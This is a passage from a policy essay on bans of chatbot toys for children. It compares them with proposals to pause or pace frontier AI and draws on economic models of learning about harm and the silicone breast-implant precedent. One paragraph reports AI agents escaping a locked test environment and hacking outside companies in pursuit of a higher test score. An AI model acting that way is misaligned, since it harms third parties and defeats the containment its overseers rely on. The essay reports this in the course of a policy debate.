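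PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes the Kumma bear, first promised to withdraw only that toy, then suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy from using its models. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) includes a statement from OpenAI that FoloToy had broken its policies.

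FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught*. The company said it had completed "a full week of rigorous review". R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that a week seemed rather short, but that the real question was whether the toys now behaved better.

Outsiders could not easily tell what had changed. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the website where owners choose Kumma's model was offering two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model. Landymore concluded that OpenAI seemed to have lifted the suspension and that the fix was mostly to drop the older GPT-4o. But a news agency report, eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, found that FoloToy's website now named Coze, a chatbot platform owned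 by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both could be right, since owners had a choice of models. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy clarified for the reporters what had changed.

Whatever FoloToy changed, it fixed the faults PIRG had found. When PIRG retested the bear in December 2025, the toy no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). The fix still worked in November 2026, a better result than Cross's doubts about a one-week audit suggested.

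Safety rules and testing could also lead to fixes for toys already sold, which a sales ban doesn't address, though Hinduja doesn't mention this. FoloToy said it had made some of its changes through its cloud system, so they could reach bears that families already owned.

### From one bear to fifty toys

Public testing revealed the problem, and public attention forced the company to fix it within weeks. Hinduja concludes that a company that responds so readily to criticism would presumably respond to enforceable rules as well.

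The other toy that PIRG caught and later tested again, the Alilo bunny, failed a second time in November 2026, which counts against this view. Hinduja published in August, before that result was known. Public testing therefore led to a lasting repair in one of these two cases, but two cases are too few to be strong evidence either way.

The two companies were also under different pressure. Kumma made headlines around the world just before Christmas, and its maker lost its supplier. Alilo advertised its bunny as running on an OpenAI model, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from the company's domain. That makes it hard for OpenAI to suspend any access Alilo has. Developers can also sign up easily. Da Costa writes in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, an article on a March 2026 PIRG report, that PIRG's researchers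 built their own AI teddy-bear chatbot in 15 minutes and that the major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card.

Outside testers would also struggle to keep up with the number of toys. The November coalition counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, and PIRG tested seven. At seven a year, PIRG would need about seven years to test them all once, and makers would change the models many times in that period. Each toy would also stay on sale until it was tested, so some children would hear the bad answers before any researcher did. PIRG has asked companies to let outside researchers test toys before release. Researchers would then reach the toys before children do, but companies would have to agree to this or be required to by law.

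FoloToy also halted sales while it looked for the fault in Kumma, and resumed them once it was satisfied. This was a small moratorium on one company's products with a condition for ending it, although the company itself decided when the condition was met. The episode is good evidence that makers can fix bad answers quickly, and that a legislature needn't stop every company's sales for four years to make that happen. It doesn't show whether such products slowly harm children's development.

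### The federal bill

A bill from Senators Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, is the closest thing in Congress to the Toy Association's "study approach." It would not ban any sales. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), Duckworth's replacement text for the bill, would give federal bodies two tasks.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, would have to start a study within six months of the bill becoming law. They would assess the risk of physical, mental, emotional and social injury at different stages of a child's development, how the toys affect learning outside school, and whether people use the parental controls. They would also review the law and good practice on marketing and children's data, and suggest what Congress, agencies and companies could do. New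 York's legislators wrote a similar list into their own bill and then removed it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces safety standards for toys, would have two years to send Congress a joint action plan. The plan would have to include recommendations on new laws or agency action, telling buyers that a toy contains a chatbot, and standards for marketing, privacy, safety and regular independent reviews.

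The bill sets a deadline for starting the study but none for finishing it, and it does not require the agencies to wait for the results before sending Congress a plan for making toys safer. They could submit the plan while the National Academies were still recruiting experts for the study. The bill also sets aside no money for the study or the plan.

One of the bill's definitions would need fixing before it could be used in a regulation. It excludes chatbots "designed to actively refer or route users" to professionals, support organisations or emergency services. The drafters presumably had crisis services in mind, but read literally, the phrase might also exempt a toy bear whose maker had added a line telling upset children to call a helpline. This matters little in a bill that only orders a study, but makers would quickly notice the loophole in a bill that carried penalties.

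The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August 2026, according to *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House. If it does not pass both before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

A federal study and the state bans could work together. The bill would not override the laws in California and New York. If it became law at the start of 2027, the action plan would be due at the start of 2029, two years before California's ban ends, so legislators in both states could read it before deciding what to do next. As a substitute for a ban, the bill is much weaker, because the plan would contain only recommendations, which Congress or an agency would then have to turn into rules. Until then,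 the toys would stay on sale with no federal standard for what they say. Supporters of the bans can fairly ask why children should use the toys before those rules exist, and an ongoing study is a weak answer to that question.

### Who would enforce the standards

Hinduja argues that a toy is easier to regulate than an app because it has an identifiable maker and already belongs to a category that the CPSC oversees. But according to Conventus Law, Peter Feldman, the agency's acting chairman, told three Democratic senators on 13 February 2026 that the CPSC is neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* reproduces the senators' January letter, in which they asked what the agency was doing about AI in toys and what further authority it needed.

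Feldman said the same to the industry at its Toy Fair. The text of his speech, CPSC's *Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission*, also excludes from the agency's remit physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". If a talking bear tells a child where the matches are and she burns her hand, the burn is probably outside the CPSC's remit on this reading, because the bear did not overheat or catch fire. A lawyer could argue, though, that talking is part of the bear's operation. Duckworth's office says the agency lacks "explicit authority" over non-physical hazards. Feldman went further and said that moving into this area would risk exceeding the limits Congress has set, so the agency is unlikely to try under his leadership.

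Feldman pointed out that new requirements added to the federal Toy Standard are mandatory. In principle, the standard, which already covers magnets and lead, could also include rules about conversation. But the CPSC would have to enforce those rules, and its acting chairman says it cannot evaluate most of the harm they would be meant to prevent. Congress would need to change the agency's mandate first, and the Duckworth-Murkowski bill doesn't do that.

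The FTC has more room to act. In March, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged it to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing unsuitable toys to parents unfairly and deceptively, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Duckworth's office. The agency's powers over such marketing suit a case in which a company advertises a toy bear's conversation as safe for children but the bear talks about bondage. They work less well against a company that makes no such promise. Federal law on children's online privacy covers the recordings these toys make, but Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* warns that a toy can comply with that law and still be unsafe.

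States already have attorneys general and consumer laws. A state legislature could require every AI toy to pass an independent test before sale, with the same penalty of $15,000 a day that New York chose for its ban. The state would then have to decide which laboratories may run the test and what counts as a pass. It would also have to check that the model on the maker's server is still the one that passed, which an inspector can't do by examining the toy in a store.

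## The case for permanent bans or a wider pause

Two groups think that a temporary ban on AI toys does too little. One sees no reason to let chatbots back into toys in 2031 and wants the ban made permanent. The other wants to halt the training of AI models far more capable than those in toys, because it worries that such models could do harm before anyone sells them. People in one group may not care about the other's cause.

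### A permanent federal ban on chatbot toys

Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, proposed a permanent ban on chatbot toys in April 2026. Under his bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8382* (2026), nobody could make the toys for sale, import them, sell them or "otherwise convey" them to another person, starting 180 days after enactment. The bill is about a page long and has no expiry date, exit criterion or research exemption.

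Moore's bill would also cover more products than the state laws do. California bans only toys that can act as companions, but the bill defines a chatbot as any technology that uses AI or machine learning to hold interactive conversations. It would therefore ban a toy that could talk only about spelling. The bill also covers child care articles, which federal law defines as products that help children of three and under to sleep, feed or teethe, so it would ban a bedside sleep machine that chats. Taken literally, the words "otherwise convey" would also stop a family from giving an old chatbot bear to a neighbour, though enforcement in such a case seems unlikely.

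The CPSC could order recalls and levy penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker. Enforcing a ban would suit the agency better than judging psychological harm, because its inspectors would only have to establish that a toy contained a chatbot. A federal ban on imports could also stop toys at the border. That matters because more than 1,500 AI toy companies operate in China, according to the Office of Congressman Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026).

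Moore said that the bill "draws a line in the sand" and appealed to "basic ethics", but most of the reasons his office gives are faults that a maker could fix. It says the toys collect children's data, hook children on unpredictable rewards and expose them to explicit content, and that their guardrails break down quickly. FoloToy repaired the guardrails of its Kumma bear, and another company could build a toy that stores no recordings. These reasons support a ban that lasts until the faults are fixed. Moore's better reason for a permanent ban is that children should not think playing with AI is like building a real relationship.

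### Uses that are wrong whatever the evidence

Some objections to AI products do not depend on their measured effects. If a toy bear tells a four-year-old that it loves her, someone might object that this deceives her, and a study showing that children with such bears learn to talk as well as other children would not answer the objection. On this view, an exit criterion is a mistake because it commits the legislature to accepting the deception once the test results are good enough. The criterion also gives companies a reason to fund studies designed to meet it. We already ban some practices, such as selling votes, without proposing a trial period to test whether they do harm.

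The objection to deception is a respectable argument for some permanent bans, but it fits Moore's bill badly. The bill bans even a toy bear that answers questions about dinosaurs and tells children that it is a machine, though such a toy deceives nobody. The objection supports a permanent rule against toys that claim to love a child, which is close to what the Cambridge researchers recommended.

The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach. Its Article 5 prohibits practices, whatever product they come in:

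- manipulating people, or exploiting weaknesses that come from their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
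- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to guess a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, outside a few exceptions such as a search for a kidnapped person.

These bans have applied since February 2025 and have no expiry date. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, while neither state toy law has such an exemption. The European Commission must assess each year whether the list of bans needs changing and report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Only a new law can change the list, and lawmakers have already added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

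This duty of review addresses a weakness of permanent bans, that nobody may ever look at them again. Unlike an exit criterion, it doesn't oblige anyone to lift a ban, whatever the review finds. If researchers showed that social scoring made people more honest, the Commission could consider the study and still keep the ban.

Even so, much of the European list depends on evidence. The ban on exploiting people's age applies only where significant harm is likely, so a regulator who wanted to use it against a toy would have to show that such harm was likely. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justify the ban on emotion recognition partly by citing doubts about the science behind it, and better science could weaken that justification. Social scoring is a clearer example of a practice lawmakers reject however well it works, but few complaints about AI toys are of that kind.

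### Banning superintelligence until two conditions are met

The other group bases its case on what advanced AI could do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists widely agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that over 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

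This proposal has an exit criterion, which the toy laws lack, but no end date, so the prohibition would never end if scientists never agreed. The criterion is also vague, because the statement leaves open who would decide that a consensus exists and how many scientists could dissent. Scientists would have to reach that consensus before anyone had built a superintelligence, so they could rely only on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. The condition about public support has little to do with safety, since voters could refuse a system that every expert considered safe.

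Some researchers want to halt more than superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that companies are on track to build superintelligence with no reliable way to control it, and that this would likely cause human extinction. They want a worldwide halt to developing and deploying the most advanced AI until researchers have good reason to think that work can safely resume, which they say might take decades. Because governments may not agree to this soon, Barnett and Scher propose first building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, monitoring of computer chips and international institutions that a halt would need.

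### Slowing down without stopping

Employees of AI companies have mostly asked for something milder. In July 2026 Reuters reported that more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number later reached 1,386. The letter says that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that it can be slowed later. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

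Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Amodei thinks today's models are strong enough, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. One can likewise demand that somebody use the time the toy bans provide.

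In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The essay instead proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, as well as before release.
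- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security could not go through further training or deployment.

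The wait is the newest idea. Models already do much of the work of building AI. They write 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could keep accelerating. Suppose, to exaggerate, that a company takes eight months to build a model and that each new model halves the time needed for the one after. The first four models would take 15 months, and all later ones would arrive within the next month. Under a 90-day wait, the company would have to spend that month working with models at least three months old, so new models could not speed up work on their successors so quickly.

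Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors. Safety and security staff may use the new model during the wait. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both measures put Anthropic at a real disadvantage in a close race, but the difference between 14 and 60 days shows why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

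Some people distrust AI companies that ask for limits on AI. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before its earlier call for a pause, and that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed several of the proposals but called the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

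### Harm before any sale

A sales ban takes effect at the point where a product meets a customer. Much of what worries this group happens earlier.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. No customer was involved, so the agents could have escaped in the same way even if OpenAI had been forbidden to sell anything. The company paused its own training afterwards, which a ban on sales would not have required.

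Internal use raises the same problem, but less visibly. A company that is banned from selling its best model can still use it to write code and design experiments for the next one, so the runaway progress that Amodei fears could happen without any sales.

Theft also bypasses a sales ban. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without its maker's filters. The file is worth stealing as soon as training ends, and a ban on selling the model would leave it on the same servers with the same security. Anthropic will spend part of its six-week delay on protecting its next model's weights, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

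The economics paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sorts these dangers into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given strength in operation, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the technology advances, however long that takes. A ban on selling a strong model removes some of the state hazard, because fewer people use the model, but it doesn't reduce the step hazard.

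A sales ban could in principle speed up training. Gan treats a company as dividing its chips among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. In one of the pauses in the paper, companies use every chip to serve customers, so they would sell more AI during the pause than before it. A sales ban would instead let a company move chips from serving customers to training, though it would also leave the company with less money to buy new ones. A ban on AI toys would have only a tiny effect.

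Gan's model also shows why slowing down isn't enough by itself. Taking longer over the same advances adds months of state hazard and removes no step hazard, so the benefit has to come from safety research done in the meantime. In the paper's main scenario, that research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17. The scenario allows 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, no schedule could meet both the safety target and that deadline. These figures rest on a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way, but the benefit of slowing down does depend on it.

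Sales bans do address harms that depend on a customer having the product. A child can hear explicit answers from an AI toy bear, or spend hours with it instead of with friends, only if somebody gives her the bear. A ban on selling a very capable model would similarly stop a criminal from renting it to plan an attack. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, focused on deployment and called for government power to block the release of dangerous models. By November, Amodei wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well.

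The criticism that a sales ban comes too late is mostly wrong for toys. The harms that Padilla and Gounardes described happen after a sale, in children's bedrooms. A general pause would be a poor substitute because companies could keep putting today's models into toys. The criticism is right about advanced models, and supporters should not present toy bans as a way to deal with them.

### Whether narrow bans help a wider pause

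Supporters of narrow bans can reply that narrow bans are the ones that pass. California's Senate approved SB 867 by 39–0. The superintelligence statement has not produced a prohibition in over a year, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A ban on selling talking toy bears is easy to understand, but *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) suggests that wider proposals have stalled partly because nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice.

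A more ambitious reply is that narrow bans build the institutions that a wider pause would need. People who want a pause agree that such institutions take time to build. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warned that without groundwork it would be too late to coordinate, or governments would have to use much worse methods. Toy bans would be a modest start if they gave a state trained inspectors, testing laboratories and some practice at deciding when to lift a ban.

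There is little sign so far that toy bans build the expertise a wider pause would need. California's law assigns no work to any agency, and New York's, without its study, assigns work only to the attorney general. An Off Switch would need people who can track computer chips and inspect training runs, and checking shops for banned toys doesn't teach those skills. A requirement to test toys would teach more, since testers would at least learn how a model's safeguards fail in long conversations.

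The order of events doesn't support the reply either. California and New York both passed laws on developers of the most advanced models in 2025, the year before their toy bans, so the bans cannot have helped those laws pass. Gounardes helped to pass New York's law, the RAISE Act. The same legislators can evidently work on both subjects.

That sequence is also mild evidence against the opposite worry, that toy bans take attention away from advanced AI, which needs it more, because two states addressed both. Attention to AI in Congress also seems to be growing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that a voter backlash against AI helped define the November midterm elections, and that the House Democratic leader had promised to make regulating AI a top priority. Still, a legislator who has voted to ban AI toys may feel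 that AI is dealt with, and neither state's record rules that out.

A conflict is more likely over what Congress concedes to pass new rules. AI companies have long wanted a federal law that overrides state laws, and they may demand one in exchange for accepting new federal rules. Amodei would leave states free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz would protect state rules on frontier models but is open to federal law overriding those on child safety. A deal on Mowshowitz's terms could keep the RAISE Act and end both toy bans.

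## Does stopping sales help anyone learn about harm?

The toy bans give two states four or five years, which are useful only if someone knows more by the end. Supporters expect research to continue while the toys are off the shelves. Hinduja expects very little, because he thinks the research that matters requires children who live with the toys. Economists have a similar debate about new technologies in general. They haven't settled it, but they have found that the answer depends on whether evidence of harm emerges with time or only with use, and whether anyone can reverse a decision to sell.

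### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a piece of wild land that somebody wants to develop. If the owner builds now and later learns that the land was worth more wild, nobody can restore it, but an owner who waits can still build next year. Waiting therefore has an extra value, beyond what the wild land is worth today, because the owner can act on what people learn in the meantime. This holds even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

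Economists call the value of waiting to learn more option value, or more strictly quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment can't be undone and there is a chance to learn more. Delay without that chance has no option value, even if the product is frightening.

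### One product over two years

Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of selling a talking bear is worth +10 to society if the bear is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, and that there is a 0.7 chance that it is harmless. The expected value of a year of sales is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a legislator who could never learn more should allow sales, but only by a small margin.

Now suppose the legislator can allow sales in year one or wait until year two, and any news about harm arrives by the start of year two and removes all doubt. If sales are irreversible, allowing them in year one commits society to sales in year two as well.

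| Source of news | Can sales be undone? | Sell now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, whether or not the bear is on sale | Yes | 1 + 7 = 8 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| Research, whether or not the bear is on sale | No | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| Only use | Yes | 1 + 7 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Only use | No | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Year two is worth 7 to a legislator who knows whether the bear is harmful and can act on that knowledge. With probability 0.7 the bear is harmless and brings in 10, and otherwise it stays off the market and brings in nothing. If the legislator has learned nothing, or has learned too late to withdraw the bear, year two is worth only 1.

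Waiting is the better choice only when research provides the information about harm and sales can't be undone. In that case, waiting is worth 7 with the research and 1 without it, so the option value is 6.

The second loss of 20 can occur even if the company switches off the bear's server, because the damage to children who had the bear in year one may last. The calculation is the same as for a bear that nobody can withdraw.

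Research might also fail to answer the question in time. If the chance that it succeeds is *q*, waiting is worth 1 + 6*q*, while selling an irreversible product is still worth 2, so waiting is better only if *q* is above one in six. That threshold is low, but a ban during which nobody does any research does not meet it.

The example is simplified. Real products can be slightly harmful, or harmful to some children and good for others, and real evidence rarely removes all doubt within a year. The example also stops after year two. If the bear could stay on the market for 20 years, learning early whether it is harmful would be worth far more. That would strengthen the case for waiting if research can answer the question, and the case for selling if people can learn the answer only from the bear's use.

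### Why economists disagree

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about a new technology's harms at the same rate however many industries use it, and that each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their model, every industry can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that switched can't switch back.

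Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure the technology is safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of that damage.

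The same illustration shows that a legislature would learn little from a five-year ban. If five years pass without a disaster, the chance of one falls from 20% to about 16%. There is also about a 4% chance that the disaster appears in that time and everybody learns the truth. A legislature with beliefs like these does have a reason to go slowly for decades. The numbers are for AI in general, and researchers could presumably learn about toys faster.

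Acemoglu and Lensman also analyse a policy much like a sales moratorium. Until a set date, a regulator keeps the new technology out of the industries where it could do the most damage and lets other industries use it. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving firms alone, but not that toys are the right industry or that 2031 is the right date.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that regulators discover harm by seeing it happen. In its two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance that the regulator notices in the first period equals the share of the market that has adopted it, so the regulator learns nothing in that period if nobody uses the technology.

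When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from sales favours selling to everyone straight away, even if the regulator is somewhat pessimistic. In the bear example, a year of sales is worthwhile on its own up to a one-in-three chance of harm. If those sales also reveal any harm in time to stop selling, the limit rises to one in two. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that an optimistic regulator should limit sales somewhat, while a pessimistic one may want to allow a few sales in order to learn.

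The two papers reach different conclusions because Gans assumes that people learn about harm through adoption, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on it. Both papers allow for irreversible adoption and treat a year without observed harm as evidence of safety. When Gans uses the other paper's assumption in his own model, calling it "lab learning", there is no longer any reason to sell in order to learn. If adoption is also irreversible, there is again a case for delay. Acemoglu and Lensman list the possibility that early adoption speeds up learning as a topic for future work.

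*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning happening at once. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears only some of the losses or keeps more than its share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator.

They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on scale that changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. Below the cap, the company may do as it likes. If the company stays below the cap, it has probably seen bad news or expects useful news. Society has even more reason than the company to be cautious, so it gains too.

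In these terms, a toy ban is a cap that stays at zero until a fixed date, regardless of what anyone learns. It also prevents any learning from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, and slow damage to a child's speech would be one. To detect it, researchers would need some children to use the toys and several years for the damage to show, but they wouldn't need a mass market. The paper leaves open where a cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

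### What a small trial is worth

In the last row of the table, only use informs and nobody can undo sales. Selling is worth 2 and waiting 1, and neither is attractive. Suppose instead that 5% of users get the bear in year one:

- In year one they gain 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on average.
- If the bear proves harmless, everybody can have it in year two, which adds 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- If it proves harmful, only the first 5% are stuck with it, which costs 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.3.

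The total is 0.05 + 7 − 0.3 = 6.75, nearly as much as waiting for research that is certain to succeed.

This assumes that 5% of users are as likely to reveal the truth as all users. Under the assumption in Gans, a trial with 5% of users would have only a 5% chance of revealing it and would be worth about 1.3, less than selling to everyone. The best plan would then be to sell to about 58% of users in year one, which would be worth about 3.

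Which figure is closer depends on how common the harm is. If it affects one child in ten, a trial of a few hundred children with a comparison group will show it, and 6.75 is about right. If it affects one in 10,000, a trial with 5% of a million users would turn up about five cases, which doctors might easily put down to chance. A trial is therefore a good substitute for mass sales only when the suspected harm is common. The developmental damage that supporters of the toy bans fear would have to be fairly common to matter much, so a trial could find it.

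### Silicone breast implants

Using a product produces evidence about its harms only if somebody keeps track of that use. American women could get silicone breast implants from 1962, and doctors used them widely for decades but learned little about their risks. *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (Bondurant, Ernster and Herdman, 1999), a review by an Institute of Medicine committee, explains why. For many years nobody had to test the implants before sale, follow the women afterwards or even record which model a woman had received.

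In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took silicone gel-filled breast implants off the general market because makers had not answered concerns about rupture and leaking silicone. It never stopped supply completely. FDA's *Update on the Safety of Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implants* (2011) says the implants remained available to women who were having a breast rebuilt after a mastectomy, had deformities from birth, or were replacing an existing implant. Women who wanted larger breasts for the first time mostly had to choose saline implants.

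Anyone who got a silicone implant under these exceptions had to join what the FDA called an adjunct study, which was meant to give patients access and researchers data. The two main makers, Allergan and Mentor, enrolled 220,577 women. Five years after the operation, Allergan still had information on 23% of its women and Mentor on 16%. Diana Zuckerman, a critic of the implants who testified to an FDA panel, put the one-year figures at 54% and 36%. With so many women missing, nobody could tell whether those who stayed were typical. Women with painful implants might have kept coming back or gone to another surgeon.

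The studies that ended the restriction were much smaller and started late. According to the FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*, the agency approved Allergan's core study in June 1998 and Mentor's in August 2000, six and eight years after the restriction began. Until the first of these, no study that could end the restriction was under way. The two studies enrolled 715 and 1,008 women. The FDA refused Allergan's application in January 2004, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Breast Implants*. A year later a panel of advisers voted 5–4 against Allergan and 7–2 for Mentor. In November 2006, 14 years after the restriction began, the agency approved both companies' implants based on three or four years of follow-up.

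Many women believed that silicone breast implants had given them lupus or other connective tissue diseases. Bondurant and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that compared women with and without implants, and found that the studies consistently showed no raised risk of these diseases. They concluded that the main danger was local complications: ruptures, painful hardening of scar tissue and repeat operations. Most of the women in those studies must have had their implants before 1992, because the diseases take time to appear and the review was published in 1999. Researchers were therefore learning from past use while the implants were off the general market.

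The alarm that led to the restriction helped bring about that research, but the restriction itself did not. In 1992 Congress asked the National Institutes of Health to investigate the implants' long-term safety. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI Study Finds No Conclusive Evidence that Breast Implants Affect Development* (2004) gives the result and shows how careful such work has to be. Many women reported connective tissue disorders, but two specialists who reviewed the medical records judged few of the cases likely to be real.

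Zuckerman and Lieberman (2005) object in *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say* that the 1999 committee did no new research and that the 17 studies covered only classic, well-defined diseases. This fairly describes the report's limits. The committee itself found far fewer good studies of vaguer symptoms.

After 2006 the FDA tried again, this time with the implants on open sale. It required each maker to follow more than 40,000 women for ten years. Mentor collected three-year data on only 21% of its participants (FDA, *Mentor MemoryGel*), while Allergan collected two-year data on 71% (FDA, *Allergan Natrelle*). The FDA sent three makers warning letters about their studies in 2019 and 2020 (FDA, *Breast Implant Postmarket Safety Information*). In an analysis of the data by outside researchers, *US FDA Breast Implant Postapproval Studies* (2019), scleroderma, a disease that hardens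 the skin, appeared to be seven times as common among participants as in the general population. That could be a real danger that earlier studies missed, or it could come from comparing women who answer questionnaires with everybody else. The researchers said they needed individual patient records to find out.

Mass use revealed a harm that no small trial could have. Among the 5 to 10 million women worldwide with breast implants, doctors reported cases of a rare lymphoma in the tissue around the implants. In July 2019, Allergan recalled the textured implants most closely linked to it. The 2019 analysis covered 99,993 women and found only one case.

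Women could buy the implants freely for 30 years, hardly at all for the next 14, and freely again after that. In each period, what doctors learned depended mostly on whether anyone recorded cases of harm. The most useful precedent for the toy bans is the research on women who already had implants. Both states let families keep the chatbot toys they own, so researchers could start following the children in those families now.

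### Neonicotinoids

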